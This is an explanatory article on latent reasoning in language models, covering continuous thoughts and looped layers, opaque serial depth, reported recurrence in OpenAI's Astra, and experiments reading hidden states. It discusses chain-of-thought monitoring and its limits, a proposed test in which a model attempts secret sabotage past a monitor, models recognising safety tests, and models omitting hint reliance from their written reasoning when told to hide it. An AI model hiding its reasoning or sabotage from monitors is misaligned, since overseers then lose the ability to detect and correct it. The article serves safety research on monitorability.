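# Will interpretability be able to read latent reasoning before it is deployed?

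## What would it mean to read hidden reasoning, and what exactly is the bet?

Latent reasoning is multi-step reasoning that a language model carries out in vectors of numbers, without writing the steps down as text. Most leading models still write out much of their reasoning in ordinary language before answering. Researchers call this text the chain of thought (CoT), and developers use automated monitors to check it for signs of misbehaviour. Interpretability is the field that tries to explain what a neural network computes by studying its internal numbers directly.

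Some designs move more of the reasoning from the text into the vectors, and Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses a limited version of one. One argument for accepting such designs is that interpretability researchers will learn to read the vectors in time, so losing the text will do little harm. Judging that argument requires knowing roughly how the models compute and what "reading" a vector would mean.

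### How a transformer computes, and why writing helps

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It turns each token into a vector, often thousands of numbers long, and passes the vectors up through a stack of layers. Within a layer, an attention step lets each position draw on the positions before it, and a small feed-forward network then reworks each position's vector separately. The vector at a given layer and position is a hidden state, or activation. From the topmost hidden state at the last position, h_t, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary:

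    next-token probabilities = softmax(W · h_t)

W is a matrix with one row per vocabulary token, and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities. The model draws one token, adds it to the end of the text and runs the whole stack again.

Some reasoning already happens inside a single run of a model. The Free Press' *AI Isn’t Human. Stop Talking About It Like It Is* gives an example from Anthropic's research on its model Claude. When asked for the colour of the fourth planet from the sun, Claude may answer "red" without writing "Mars", even though a pattern of numbers inside it corresponds to Mars.

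The number of layers limits how many of these hidden steps a model can take in a row. Current frontier models have around 100 layers, according to the blog Astral Codex Ten. Information in a transformer travels up through the layers and forward to later positions, but never back down, so a result that first appears in layer 80 cannot be an input to layer 5, at that position or any later one. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) note in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that the only way around this is for the model to write a token, which re-enters at the bottom of the stack. To solve a problem that needs more consecutive steps than the layers allow, the model must therefore write down an intermediate result and continue from there. Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, compares this to jotting down your working on a hard maths problem.

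Complexity theory supports this picture. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) note in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* that, if some widely believed conjectures hold, a computer can efficiently solve some problems step by step that no shallow circuit of feasible size can solve. One is planning in an environment with random outcomes.

The argument only covers tasks too hard for a model to complete in one run. Models often write out their reasoning on easier tasks too, but Korbak and colleagues distinguish this tendency from the need to write. The argument also doesn't show that people can understand the written reasoning, since a model could in principle use English words as a private code. In practice, models learn language from human writing and mostly use words as people do.

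The main reason to bypass text is that it carries little information. In *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025) trained a model with a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens, so each written token conveys at most 16 bits, while the hidden state behind it holds 5,280 numbers. Quanta Magazine (2025) likens the loss to digitising a photograph. Text also wastes computation. In *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) point out that most tokens in a written solution are there for fluency, yet the model spends nearly the same computation on each of them as on the few that take real planning.

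### Continuous thoughts and looped layers

*Reasoning Beyond Language*, a survey by Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), sorts latent reasoning designs by whether the extra computation runs along the sequence, from one position to the next, or up through the layers at a single position.

Continuous thoughts run along the sequence. Instead of drawing a token, the model takes its last hidden state and uses it as the next input. In a slightly simplified form of the notation that Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, use:

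    h_t = F(prompt, earlier thoughts)
    next input = g(h_t)

F is the whole transformer, h_t is the thought at step t, and g turns the hidden state into a suitable input. In Coconut, introduced by Hao and colleagues, g leaves the hidden state unchanged. In CODI, a later design, g is a small learned network. After a set number of thoughts, the model returns to ordinary tokens and writes its answer.

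Coconut first learns from written solutions. In stage k of the training, the researchers replace the first k written steps with k × c continuous thoughts, where c is a number they choose, and score the model only on the remaining text. This doesn't reward a thought for translating the step it replaced. Hao and colleagues acknowledge this and see it as an advantage, because the model may find better representations than human language offers. But it is also a warning to anyone trying to read the thoughts, because they may not correspond to any sentence.

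Recurrent depth, also called a looped transformer, adds computation in the vertical direction. Take a model with four layers and run layers 2 and 3 three times before going on to layer 4:

    1 → 2–3 → 2–3 → 2–3 → 4

In an example from Astral Codex Ten, a model with four stored layers runs its middle two three times, so the data pass through 1 + (3 × 2) + 1 = 8 layers of processing. Geiping and colleagues built a larger model of this kind, with two layers before the loop, four inside it and two after. Running the loop 32 times gives 2 + (4 × 32) + 2 = 132 layers of processing from eight stored layers. Each pass through the loop receives the original input and the state from the previous pass. Because the number of passes varied at random during training, a user can raise or lower it when running the model.

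A looped model still writes out its reasoning. Sebastian Raschka, who writes technical explainers on language models, stresses that looping adds hidden computation before each token, just as extra layers would. An eight-layer model without a loop would hide as long a chain of steps as the looped four-layer one. The worry is more about how much hidden computation a developer can add, since running the loop again needs no new weights.

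Continuous thoughts lack that natural stopping point, because one run feeds the next without a token in between. A model that uses them may still produce text. *Full-bandwidth Transformer* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) feeds back both the sampled token and the top hidden state, so the model writes as usual while also carrying forward information that isn't in the text. A fluent chain of thought therefore doesn't show that the reasoning went through it.

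### Opaque serial depth

These designs share a measurable property, opaque serial depth, which is the longest chain of computing steps a model can take without passing through readable text. It is four layers for the plain model above and eight for the looped one. If the plain model produced ten continuous thoughts in a row, the depth would be about forty.

Layers make a poor unit, because nobody has an agreed definition of one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore treat the computation as a circuit of elementary operations, mark certain points in it as readable, and measure the longest path between readable points. Since the same function can have many circuits, they take the shallowest one of reasonable size. Adding up n numbers costs about log₂ n steps, because a circuit can add them in pairs, then add the pairs, and so on. For a transformer with L layers, vectors of length D and a text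 of T tokens, the depth grows as

    L × (log T + log D)

Continuous thoughts multiply this by the number of thoughts. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate an upper bound of 4,490 steps for Google's Gemma 3 1B and 11,662 for the larger Gemma 3 27B. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) use slightly different elementary operations in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* and find no open-weight model with written reasoning above 17,000. A hundred continuous thoughts would raise the bound for a model the size of Gemma 3 1B to roughly 449,000.

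All of these figures depend on which points count as readable. DiffusionGemma, for example, drafts many tokens in parallel and revises them over repeated steps. In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) calculated that the model's opaque depth is 28.6 times that of a comparable ordinary model if people cannot read the intermediate drafts, and 1.1 times if they can.

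Brown-Cohen and colleagues offer two tests for whether a point in a model's computation is readable. Under the first, it is readable if people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from that point alone. Under the second, it is readable if training shaped it to imitate human writing. Sheffield and colleagues adopt a fairly permissive form of the training test, partly so that a developer can apply it before building the model. Under their rule, ordinary written reasoning counts as readable even if later training, such as rewarding the model for correct answers, has made it hard to follow. They do not count text from a natural language autoencoder, a pair of models that turns an activation into words and back, because its training makes the words a code for the activation.

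Under the question-answering test, a good enough interpretability tool could make a hidden state readable and so lower a model's opaque depth without changing the model, but under the rule that Sheffield and colleagues use, no tool could do that. Anyone who expects interpretability to replace the text has to accept something like the question-answering test and say which questions the tool must be able to answer.

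### Content, cause and coverage

Those questions come at three levels, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

Content refers to the information present in a hidden state. To look for it, a researcher might train a probe, a small classifier that detects one property, and find that it can tell "Mars" from "Venus" in Claude's activations. Another method, the logit lens, applies the output matrix W to a hidden state from an intermediate layer to see which words score highest. If "Mars" scores highest, the hidden state contains that information.

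A hidden state can contain information that the model doesn't use. Testing whether the information causally affects what the model does requires an intervention. With activation patching, a researcher replaces the hidden state with one from another run, say a run about the third planet, and checks whether the answer changes from "red" to "blue". Aswal and colleagues argue that research on latent reasoning has too often skipped this step, and that people should treat continuous thoughts as "hidden computation, not hidden explanation".

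Coverage is the question of whether the reading missed anything important. Suppose a tool finds Mars and an intervention confirms that Mars produced the answer. The same hidden state might also encode that the question looks like part of a safety test, and neither result would reveal it. Coverage is much harder to establish than the other two because it is a claim that something is absent. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest stress tests that deliberately search for questions a reader cannot answer even though the needed information is known to be present. These tests can reveal gaps but cannot show that there are none.

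Content can be enough for a safety monitor whose job is to catch some misbehaviour. Korbak and colleagues note that even a monitor with many false alarms is useful where it is easy to have the model try again. Much more depends on the monitor when a developer treats the absence of alarms as a reason to deploy a model, and developers do rely on this. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, writes in the forum post *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese* ("neuralese" is a nickname for reasoning in vectors) that the most important argument in developers' risk reports is currently that models cannot yet carry out sophisticated sabotage without auditing or monitoring catching it. That kind of argument needs coverage of any reasoning that could lead the model to do serious harm, but not of every detail of the computation. Cause therefore matters too, because a monitor can safely ignore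 information that never affects the model's behaviour.

Written reasoning provides part of this coverage because of the model's architecture. If a harmful plan takes a long chain of steps, some of the chain has to pass through the text, whether or not anyone thought to look for that plan. A short plan may still fit inside one run, and the text may show the harmless steps and leave out the incriminating ones. A developer who moves the long chains into hidden states loses even this partial coverage and would need the interpretability tool to replace it.

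### The bet

Hubinger reports the argument as one that defenders of latent reasoning make: it may pose no problem for auditing, because good interpretability techniques will let auditors read it. A related idea appears in *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025), which lists training a second model to translate the reasoning into text as an alternative to keeping the original text monitorable. Written out as premises, with the conclusion last, the bet is this:

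1. Interpretability tools will reach the level of reading that safety monitoring needs.
2. They will reach it before the designs that need them are in wide use.
3. They will be affordable to run on those models.
4. What they reveal will be at least as good as the text that developers give up.
5. So it is acceptable to drop the text now.

The conclusion needs all four premises. Someone who gave each an 80% chance and treated them as independent would give the conclusion about a 41% chance. The premises are surely not independent, since one big advance in the tools would help with several at once, but general optimism about interpretability still falls well short of establishing the conclusion. A tool might read hidden states very well but arrive two years late, or arrive on time but be so expensive that a developer runs it on only one conversation in a thousand. The fourth premise, however,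 is easier to meet than it seems, because the text is itself an imperfect record.

In a weaker version of the bet, developers drop the text only once the tools have passed a test. Hubinger proposes a test in which a model gets an ordinary task together with a secret sabotage task, and the testers do what they can to bring out its best attempt. The monitor may use any interpretability technique the company uses in practice. The company deploys the model internally only if it still cannot complete the sabotage without the monitor catching it. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) makes a compatible request, asking companies to publish in advance what evidence would persuade them that a latent design does not reduce monitorability.

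This version is an improvement because nobody has to forecast when the tools will arrive, but the test becomes the difficult part. One reply to Hubinger is that such tests only measure whether a monitor catches a few kinds of behaviour the testers already know to look for, whereas reading written reasoning also turns up things nobody was looking for. Another objection in the same reply is that by the time there is a model to test, the company has already paid for the training run and has a strong incentive to find that the model passed.

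## Has hidden reasoning already been deployed?

The bet assumes that tools for reading latent reasoning will arrive before the designs that need them are widely used. Several developers have already released models with the mildest of these designs, which runs a model's layers more than once before writing each token. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reportedly uses it too. There is no public evidence of a commercial model that reasons in vectors instead of text.

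### Three degrees of hidden reasoning

The simplest way to hide more reasoning is to do more computation before each written token. In July 2026, the Chinese recruitment company Boss Zhipin released a small open-weight model that does this. *Nanbeige4.2-3B*, by the company's research group, Nanbeige LLM Lab (2026), describes how each hidden state passes through the whole stack of layers twice. According to Raschka, the model stores 22 layers, so the data pass through 44, and it is the first notable open-weight model to use this approach. ByteDance's Ouro models, also openly available, repeat their layers more times. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang, 2026) reports that the larger one runs 48 layers four times, for 192 layers of processing. All these models still write out their reasoning in ordinary tokens.

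A model can also pass hidden vectors from one step to the next while it writes. The *Full-bandwidth Transformer* does this, but it is a research model. The difference between this design and plain looping depends on how the model uses its KV cache, the vectors a transformer stores for each earlier token so that later positions can attend to them. If each pass through the loop has its own cache, the first pass over a new token can attend only to what the first pass over earlier tokens produced. The hidden chain is then at most as long as one trip through all the loops.

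A developer can save memory by making the passes share a cache. Depending on how the sharing works, the first pass over a new token may then read results that the last pass produced for the previous token. A chain of hidden steps could continue from token to token without going through the text, and it could grow as long as the text itself. Nanbeige LLM Lab found that sharing halved the cache's memory use, but kept separate caches because the model performed better with them. OpenAI has not said which arrangement Astra uses.

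Reasoning in continuous thoughts is the most hidden kind, because the model writes no text while it reasons. Coconut and CODI, both research models, work this way. Google's DiffusionGemma is harder to classify, because its intermediate drafts may or may not count as text.

### The report about Astra

On 1 September 2026, the technology publication The Information reported that OpenAI had built its forthcoming Astra model with recurrent depth. Hashim writes that the claim came from an anonymous source "with knowledge of Astra's development". Kahn (2026), in *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step*, adds that OpenAI used the method for only part of the model.

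Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied on X that the depth of computation in the company's current frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4", a model from 2023. He also said he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting" (TNW, 2026). Hashim notes that Pachocki didn't deny that Astra uses recurrence. Kahn reports that Pachocki and several colleagues said OpenAI had limited the looping so that people could still read the model's reasoning, which would amount to confirming that Astra uses recurrence.

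OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the training of reasoning models in general terms, in a section on data and training, and doesn't give the number of layers or loops. When Hashim's publication asked for more detail, OpenAI referred it to Pachocki's post. Pachocki had said that the company would share more about the architecture later.

Three days after the release, Pachocki (2026) published *An Alien Mind*, an essay about monitoring that gives three reasons why written reasoning is becoming harder to rely on. Models now mix their reasoning with messages and tool use that OpenAI has to supervise in training. They are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and better pretraining lets them do more without writing anything. Looping is not one of the three reasons. According to The Stack, OpenAI also said it was confident that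 architectural changes had not caused the fall in Astra's monitorability. This implies that the architecture did change, but not how. Architectural changes are also hard to separate cleanly from better pretraining, since a developer might loop layers to get a model that performs better after pretraining.

The subject came up again in October, after OpenAI fired three safety researchers. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* lists two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, as its first two authors. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that the three had been pushing inside the company for industry-wide commitments to keep AI reasoning monitorable. They denied rumours that they had tipped off The Information. OpenAI said it had dismissed them for mishandling sensitive information, not for raising safety concerns. Neither side gave new details about how many times Astra loops or which layers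 it loops through.

### What "a factor of two" tells us

Pachocki's figure compares Astra's depth to GPT-4's, but OpenAI never published the number of layers in GPT-4. Astral Codex Ten supposes, for illustration, that GPT-4 had 120 layers, in which case Astra could have up to 240. Those could be 240 separate layers, 40 layers run once plus 100 run twice, or 40 run once plus 50 run four times. Pachocki's figure is consistent with all three designs. The difference matters little for monitoring the text, because equal depth allows equally long hidden chains.

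Doubling the number of layers is also not unusual. OpenAI went from 48 layers in GPT-2 to 96 in GPT-3, as Astral Codex Ten points out, and nobody complained that the extra layers hid the model's reasoning.

Suppose a harmful plan takes 1,000 layers of consecutive processing. A model with 120 layers needs at least nine runs to complete it, with eight written tokens in between. A model with 240 layers needs at least five runs, with four tokens in between. The plan still has to pass through the text, but at half as many points. A model that could loop its way to 1,000 layers wouldn't have to write any of it down. Pachocki's reply is reassuring in that, if the figure is right, Astra still needs written reasoning for long problems.

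Depth is a much weaker guide to what a model can do within a single run. The larger Ouro model already has 192 layers, more than the 180 imagined for Astra in Astral Codex Ten. Yet Wang and colleagues left agent and coding tasks out of their tests because those tasks are too hard for current open looped models. A much bigger, better-trained model can do far more in the same number of steps, and Astra solves harder problems than its predecessors without writing anything. A promise to limit depth is therefore weaker than it sounds if the model keeps improving in other ways.

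Wang and colleagues provide some experimental evidence on how doubling the depth affects written reasoning. They ran the Ouro models with four, six and eight loops on questions whose prompts contained a hint, such as the correct answer presented as the user's guess. In one version, the prompt also told the model not to reveal what had driven its answer. A second model then read the written reasoning and judged whether it openly relied on the hint. The score is roughly the share of hint-driven answers in which the second model detected that reliance.

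Increasing the smaller Ouro model's loops from four to eight cut the score from 77.9% to 41.8% on logic questions, from 40.8% to 23.6% on science questions and from 54.4% to 43.6% on engineering questions. The score stayed fairly level on the other five kinds of task. Changes in how often the models answered correctly didn't explain the drops.

These models are much smaller than Astra, and they normally run four loops, so eight is outside their usual setting. The researchers also compared looped models with ordinary ones of similar size or depth and found no consistent difference, although the models' training differed as well. The results fit the view that extra depth can make it easier for a model to leave something out of the text, at least on some tasks, and that it matters little whether the depth comes from loops or separate layers.

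Pachocki's figure also covers only the models OpenAI had in September, and a developer can sometimes add loops after training. Buck Shlegeris, chief executive of Redwood Research, warned that OpenAI could add so many loops that nobody could monitor the model through its text. His warning appears in Mynet's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zekâ tekniği endişe yarattı*, a Turkish summary of TechCrunch's coverage. Whether Astra would benefit from many more loops depends on how OpenAI trained it, which the company hasn't disclosed.

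### Why developers loop layers

The main attraction of looping layers is that it saves memory. A company has to hold all of a model's weights in the memory of expensive chips, and a layer takes up the same room whether the model uses it once or ten times. Understanding AI gives the example of a model with 100 layers looped twice, which might reason nearly as well as one with 200 separate layers while costing less to deploy.

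Looping doesn't reduce the computation per token. Raschka points out that running Nanbeige's 22 layers twice takes almost twice as much computation as running them once. Kahn describes recurrent depth as a way to use less computing power per prompt, but any saving comes from replacing a larger model that performs about as well, or from writing fewer tokens.

*Closing the Loop* (Marchenko, Bezrukov and colleagues, 2026) measured this trade-off by training looped and ordinary models on the same data. With equal computation at run time, the looped model nearly matched an ordinary model with 3.9 billion parameters on reasoning and reading comprehension, despite having 37% as many parameters, and it generated text just as fast. But it cost 1.4 times as much to train. Looping therefore looks most attractive when a developer expects to run a model heavily or wants it to fit on small hardware.

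Finished models can look more impressive than this. Nanbeige4.2-3B beats Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma4-12B, two considerably larger models, on a range of agent tasks. But Nanbeige LLM Lab also enlarged and improved the training data, so the lead can't all be attributed to the loop.

*The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu, 2026) gives a more basic reason to want recurrence, arguing that ordinary transformers are bad at keeping track of a changing situation. In a board game, for example, each move builds on the last one, so a transformer following a long game runs out of layers. Writing the position down solves the problem, but some forms of hidden reasoning can solve it too.

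### Why they don't loop without limit

Every extra pass requires more computation in both training and use. *Loop the Loopies!* (2026) points out that training a model with N loops multiplies the computation required by about N. A looped model should therefore be compared with the larger ordinary model that the same amount of computation could have trained. Earlier work found that looped models could have less capacity than those larger models, because repeating a layer adds processing but no new room to store knowledge.

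Nanbeige LLM Lab settled on two passes because more passes improved the model only marginally and made training much slower and less stable. The memory savings are also limited, because two passes need twice the cache if each pass has its own. *Nanbeige4.2-3B on Apple Silicon* (2026) adds that a straightforward implementation also doubles the memory needed to process the prompt, and that this memory grows with the square of the prompt's length. This will rarely matter in a data centre running a small model, but it can be catastrophic for long agent tasks on a laptop that shares its memory between the model and everything else.

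Once the model is in use, hidden steps leave less computation for written ones. If a user's budget is fixed, doubling the computation per token roughly halves the number of tokens the model can write. Astral Codex Ten infers that OpenAI found the best balance at between two and four times the computation per token, nowhere near a thousand. That is a guess, but it fits what the Nanbeige researchers found at a much smaller scale.

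Dropping the text altogether makes training harder. Transformers first learn from human writing, which is full of people working through problems in words. Astral Codex Ten argues that this is a large part of how they know how to use a chain of thought, and that developers can't yet train them to reason in vectors until they reach an answer. There are no human examples of such vectors to imitate. Training is also slower. A transformer can learn from every position in a written solution at once because all the tokens are already there, but it has to compute continuous thoughts one at a time, since each depends on the one before it.

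These obstacles reflect current methods and prices, and some are already shrinking. Earlier large-scale recipes for looped models needed several stages of training. Marchenko and colleagues found that they could train in a single stage by gradually increasing the learning rate at the start and more strongly constraining how the model determines when to stop looping. Training remained stable over 1.48 trillion tokens.

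### Other developers

Looping is still uncommon among open-weight models. Wang and colleagues found only a few families of looped models, mostly small and mostly without the later training that makes a model good at reasoning. As recently as July, *Loop the Loopies!* said earlier looped designs offered no clear path to a trillion-parameter flagship model. If The Information's report is right, OpenAI had already found a way to use loops in a flagship.

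Much less is public about OpenAI's main competitors. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have discussed the technique, according to Mynet, which cites TechCrunch's account of a report in The Information. That is third-hand, and discussing a technique doesn't mean using it. Neither company appears to have said whether its products loop layers. Google DeepMind has some research interest, since Mozer and his co-authors work there, and researchers at Meta helped develop Coconut, but this research doesn't show what either company's products do.

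Anthropic's Claude Mythos is rumoured to loop its layers, but Anthropic has never confirmed this. Starlog describes OpenMythos, an open-source attempt to reconstruct the rumoured architecture. The project can show how such a model might work, but it isn't evidence of what Anthropic built.

Several of the experts Kahn interviewed worried less about Astra itself than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further. Outsiders would find it hard to tell whether this was happening. The public learned about Astra's looping from an anonymous source two days before the release, and still doesn't know how many loops it uses. A competitor could add more loops, or start passing vectors alongside the text, without announcing either change. Anyone who would accept hidden reasoning only once interpretability tools can read it therefore needs developers to disclose their architectures.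 Otherwise, a company could break that condition without anyone outside noticing.

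## What have researchers managed to read in latent reasoning models?

In small models that do school arithmetic, researchers have recovered whole solutions from continuous thoughts, one intermediate result after another. Those models were trained on written solutions, and their hidden reasoning is only a few steps long. Results are more mixed for larger models, looped models and models not trained on written steps. DiffusionGemma, a released model with 26 billion parameters, is also largely readable, partly because of how Google built it.

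### The logit lens on a simple puzzle

In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) studied Coconut and CODI versions of two small language models, GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters) and Llama-3.2-1B (about a billion). Each model produces six continuous thoughts before writing its answer. They tested the models on arithmetic word problems and two sets of logic puzzles.

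Their main tool was the logit lens, which works like this:

1. Run the model and save the final-layer hidden state at each latent position. This is the vector from which the model makes its next input.
2. Multiply the vector by the output matrix W, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score.
3. Sort the tokens by score and keep the top ten.

An ordinary model scores its next token the same way, so the lens shows which words the model would most likely have written at that point.

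In one of the test problems, Carmen needs 10 minutes for a crossword and 5 minutes for a sudoku. She solves 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus, and the question is how long she spends on them. A written solution would be 10 × 3 = 30, then 5 × 8 = 40, then 30 + 40 = 70. The Coconut version of GPT-2 Small answered correctly, and its thoughts looked like this through the lens:

| Latent position | Numbers near the top of the list | Likely role |
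|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 and 10 | Inputs to the first product |
| 1 | 30 | Time on crosswords |
| 2 | None | Unclear |
| 3 | 5 and 8 | Inputs to the second product |
| 4 | 40 | Time on sudokus |
| 5 | 30 | The first product again |
| 6 | 70 | Total |

The model feeds back the vectors from positions 0 to 5, and position 6 is the output after the last one. The lens shows the results 30, 40 and 70 in the right order, with the inputs to each product just before it. But these models rarely encode the operation itself, so researchers have to infer from the numbers that the model multiplied 10 by 3.

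The lens can also show where a model went wrong. In another problem, Bailey starts with some money, receives $5 a week for 8 weeks and ends up with $100. She started with $60, but the model answered 140. The lens shows 40 and then 140 in the model's latent thoughts, so the model seems to have added the allowance to the $100 instead of subtracting it.

### How often the solution is there

Examples like these are easy to cherry-pick, so Dilgren and Wiegreffe wrote a program to search for solutions. It works backwards from the final answer through a known correct solution, checking that each number appears in a top-ten list somewhere before the result it helps to produce. A solution counts only if the program finds every step.

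For the Coconut version of GPT-2 Small, the program found the standard solution in 54% of the arithmetic problems that the model answered correctly. Accepting other valid solutions raised this to 65%, and no longer requiring numbers from the question to appear in the thoughts raised it to 93%. By this last measure, the other three models scored between 65% and 71%. When those numbers were required, these models scored only 8% to 17%, because they mostly encode the results of steps and not the numbers that went into them.

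With ten tokens at every position, a program might find a solution by chance. To check, the researchers also searched for solutions to unrelated problems with the same number of steps. Even with five attempts per problem, they found a match in only 2% to 8% of cases, so the lens was evidently picking up something real. The search also missed some solutions for fairly trivial reasons. In one problem, the intermediate result 21 was not on the list, but 210 and 2100 were.

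Reading a latent thought is of little use if it doesn't affect the model's answer. On the logic puzzles, the models nearly always gave the same answer even when the researchers removed all the latent thoughts. The thoughts did matter on arithmetic, where replacing them with average thoughts from many problems lowered accuracy by 5.8 to 31.5 percentage points. The 65% to 93% range therefore applies only to arithmetic.

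Even on arithmetic, continuous thoughts may not help much. Dilgren and Wiegreffe also trained models that could answer directly, after written reasoning or after continuous thoughts. Models scored at most 5.9 points higher with continuous thoughts than when answering directly, and two of the four scored slightly lower.

Finding a solution in the thoughts doesn't prove that the model used it, as Dilgren and Wiegreffe acknowledge. An earlier study of CODI, which they build on, tested this with activation patching. On three-step problems, the third of the six thoughts held the first intermediate result and the fifth held the second. Replacing one of these vectors with one that held the same result from other problems left accuracy unchanged. Swapping in a vector that held a different result sometimes changed the answer to the one that result would give, and did so much more often than a random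 vector. This is evidence that, for this small model and this kind of problem, the thoughts hold intermediate results and the model uses them to reach its answer.

### Reading without an answer key

The search program needs a correct solution to look for, and a monitor usually won't have one. Dilgren and Wiegreffe's second method doesn't need one. At each position, it assumes that the highest-ranked whole number is the result of a step. It lists the calculations that could produce that number from the numbers in the question, the results of earlier steps and the numbers in a nearby thought. Then it tests each calculation by changing a number in the question and rerunning the model. If the calculation is right, the result at that position should change to match.

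In one problem, Ali has 22 medals and Izzy has 5 fewer, and the lens shows 17 at the third position. The method generates two possible formulas for 17, which are 22 − 5 and, because the question also contains a 10, 5 + 22 − 10. The first formula passes all three tests and the second passes one. The method then finds 22 + 17 = 39 and 39 × 10 = 390, which completes the solution.

The researchers tested the method on 460 arithmetic problems whose numbers suited it. When the Coconut version of GPT-2 Small answered correctly, the method found a full solution 93% of the time if each step had to pass at least one of three tests. This fell to 84% if each step had to pass two tests and 67% if it had to pass all three. The 67% figure deserves the most weight because a wrong formula can easily pass a single test. For example, if the test changes Ali's 22 medals to 25, both formulas above predict 20.

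The method succeeded much less often on wrong answers, by up to 62 percentage points. Dilgren and Wiegreffe suggest that a missing solution might therefore warn that an answer is unreliable. The warning would be noisy, because under the strict test a third of the correct answers from their best model would also trigger it.

Moving from GPT-2 Small to the larger Llama-3.2-1B changed the success rate by no more than 8 points for CODI but lowered it by up to 49 points for Coconut.

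### Larger language models

*Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (Chang, Bai et al., 2026) applied Coconut and CODI to models with up to 8 billion parameters. The researchers averaged the thoughts that roughly corresponded to each written step and trained a linear formula to predict the hidden state at the end of that step. The formula's predictions had a cosine similarity to the target 0.61 higher than the raw thoughts did, where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction. When the researchers put the thoughts directly through the logit lens, the top token matched the written step 38% of the time.

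Chang and colleagues' conclusion that the thoughts are faithful, compressed versions of the reasoning steps looks too strong given their own causal tests. Removing all the thoughts changed only 10.7% of the answers, so most answers didn't depend on them. When the researchers transplanted reasoning from one problem into another, written reasoning changed the answer 95% of the time, compared with 2.5% for the thoughts.

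Small edits to a single early thought changed up to 24.1% of the answers, more than removing all the thoughts did. A vector can evidently steer an answer even when the model hardly depends on it in normal use, so steering is a poor measure of how much reasoning a vector contains. Edits that used the researchers' findings to improve performance raised accuracy by 0.4 to 1.8 points across models and tasks. This gain is modest but consistent with having found something real.

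Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Hidden-State Recurrence*, trained a more capable model that was harder to read. They taught Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model, to enter and leave latent reasoning by writing a marker token at each end. It solved 79.3% of the competition-style maths problems in MATH-500, compared with 53.6% for the best earlier design of the same type. It wrote an average of about 1,700 ordinary tokens per problem, which means much of its reasoning was still in the text.

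At every latent position, the logit lens mostly returned the marker for leaving latent reasoning. At the first position, it also returned some vaguely relevant words lower in the ranking, such as "inverse", "arc" and "angle" on a trigonometry problem. Yang and colleagues warn against treating this output as a faithful reconstruction of the reasoning.

They argue that nearly all the useful computation happens in the first latent step, after which the model is ready to leave latent reasoning. To test whether that step matters, they looked at problems the model had answered correctly with latent reasoning. Replacing the hidden vectors with zeros reduced accuracy from 100% to 33.3%. Skipping the latent steps altogether reduced it by 19 points, and replacing the vectors with random ones of the same length reduced it by only 9.5 points.

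Yang and colleagues take this as evidence that the model computes something specific to each problem, but it remains unclear how much there was to read. Random vectors contain nothing about the problem, yet using them did little damage, which is evidence against their interpretation. A row of zeros may simply be an input that the model can't handle. The percentages are also all multiples of 1/21, which suggests a very small sample.

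### Looped and recurrent models

Continuous thoughts come from the point where a model would normally choose a word. Most hidden states in a looped model come from the middle of the computation, so it is less obvious how to translate them.

*Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that what can be read from Huginn-3.5B, the looped model built by Geiping and colleagues, depends on the lens and the layer. The paper compared the ordinary logit lens with a "coda lens", which first sends the hidden state through the two layers that normally follow the loop. On an arithmetic problem, the ordinary lens decoded the output of the loop's fourth layer as words such as "unity" and "friendships", while the coda lens decoded the same vector as digits. At the loop's first layer, the ordinary lens gave mostly digits and the coda lens gave words such as "answer" and "clarification".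 Someone who tried only one lens at one layer could easily have concluded that the model wasn't representing numbers.

Lu and colleagues then looked for step-by-step reasoning, using the better lens for each layer. On a problem like 2 × 3 + 1, such reasoning should make 6 prominent before 7. In the 67 suitable problems that the model got right, both numbers rose quickly and together during the first few loops. In most examples, the two swapped order at around the sixth loop, but the researchers couldn't explain why.

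Huginn may not have been doing much latent reasoning, so this is weak evidence that latent reasoning in looped models is unreadable. The model solved only 19% of these one-digit problems. On a standard set of school maths problems, more loops raised its score from 3.1% to 4.9% when it didn't write out its reasoning, compared with at least 24.9% when it did.

BlueDot Impact's *Interpreting Latent Reasoning in the Depth-Recurrent Transformer*, the result of a 30-hour research sprint, had more success with the coda lens, which its author arrived at independently. It followed Huginn as the model added 732 and 359. The model's leading candidate for the third digit of the answer, 1091, was 0 until loop 22 and then changed to 9. Seeing a guess improve over time is useful, but it isn't the same as reading a chain of intermediate steps.

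In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, Rodrigues and Kang (2026) studied the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, a recurrent model that can do its task well. The model has only 27 million parameters and isn't a language model. It takes a puzzle such as a Sudoku or a maze and repeatedly updates two internal states, one fast and one slow, before producing a completed grid.

Probes could extract a lot from those states. On Sudoku, they detected with about 88% accuracy whether a cell broke the rules for its row, column or box. But removing the directions the probes had found changed performance no more than removing random directions. The states contained the information, but the model didn't seem to depend on it in the form the probes had found.

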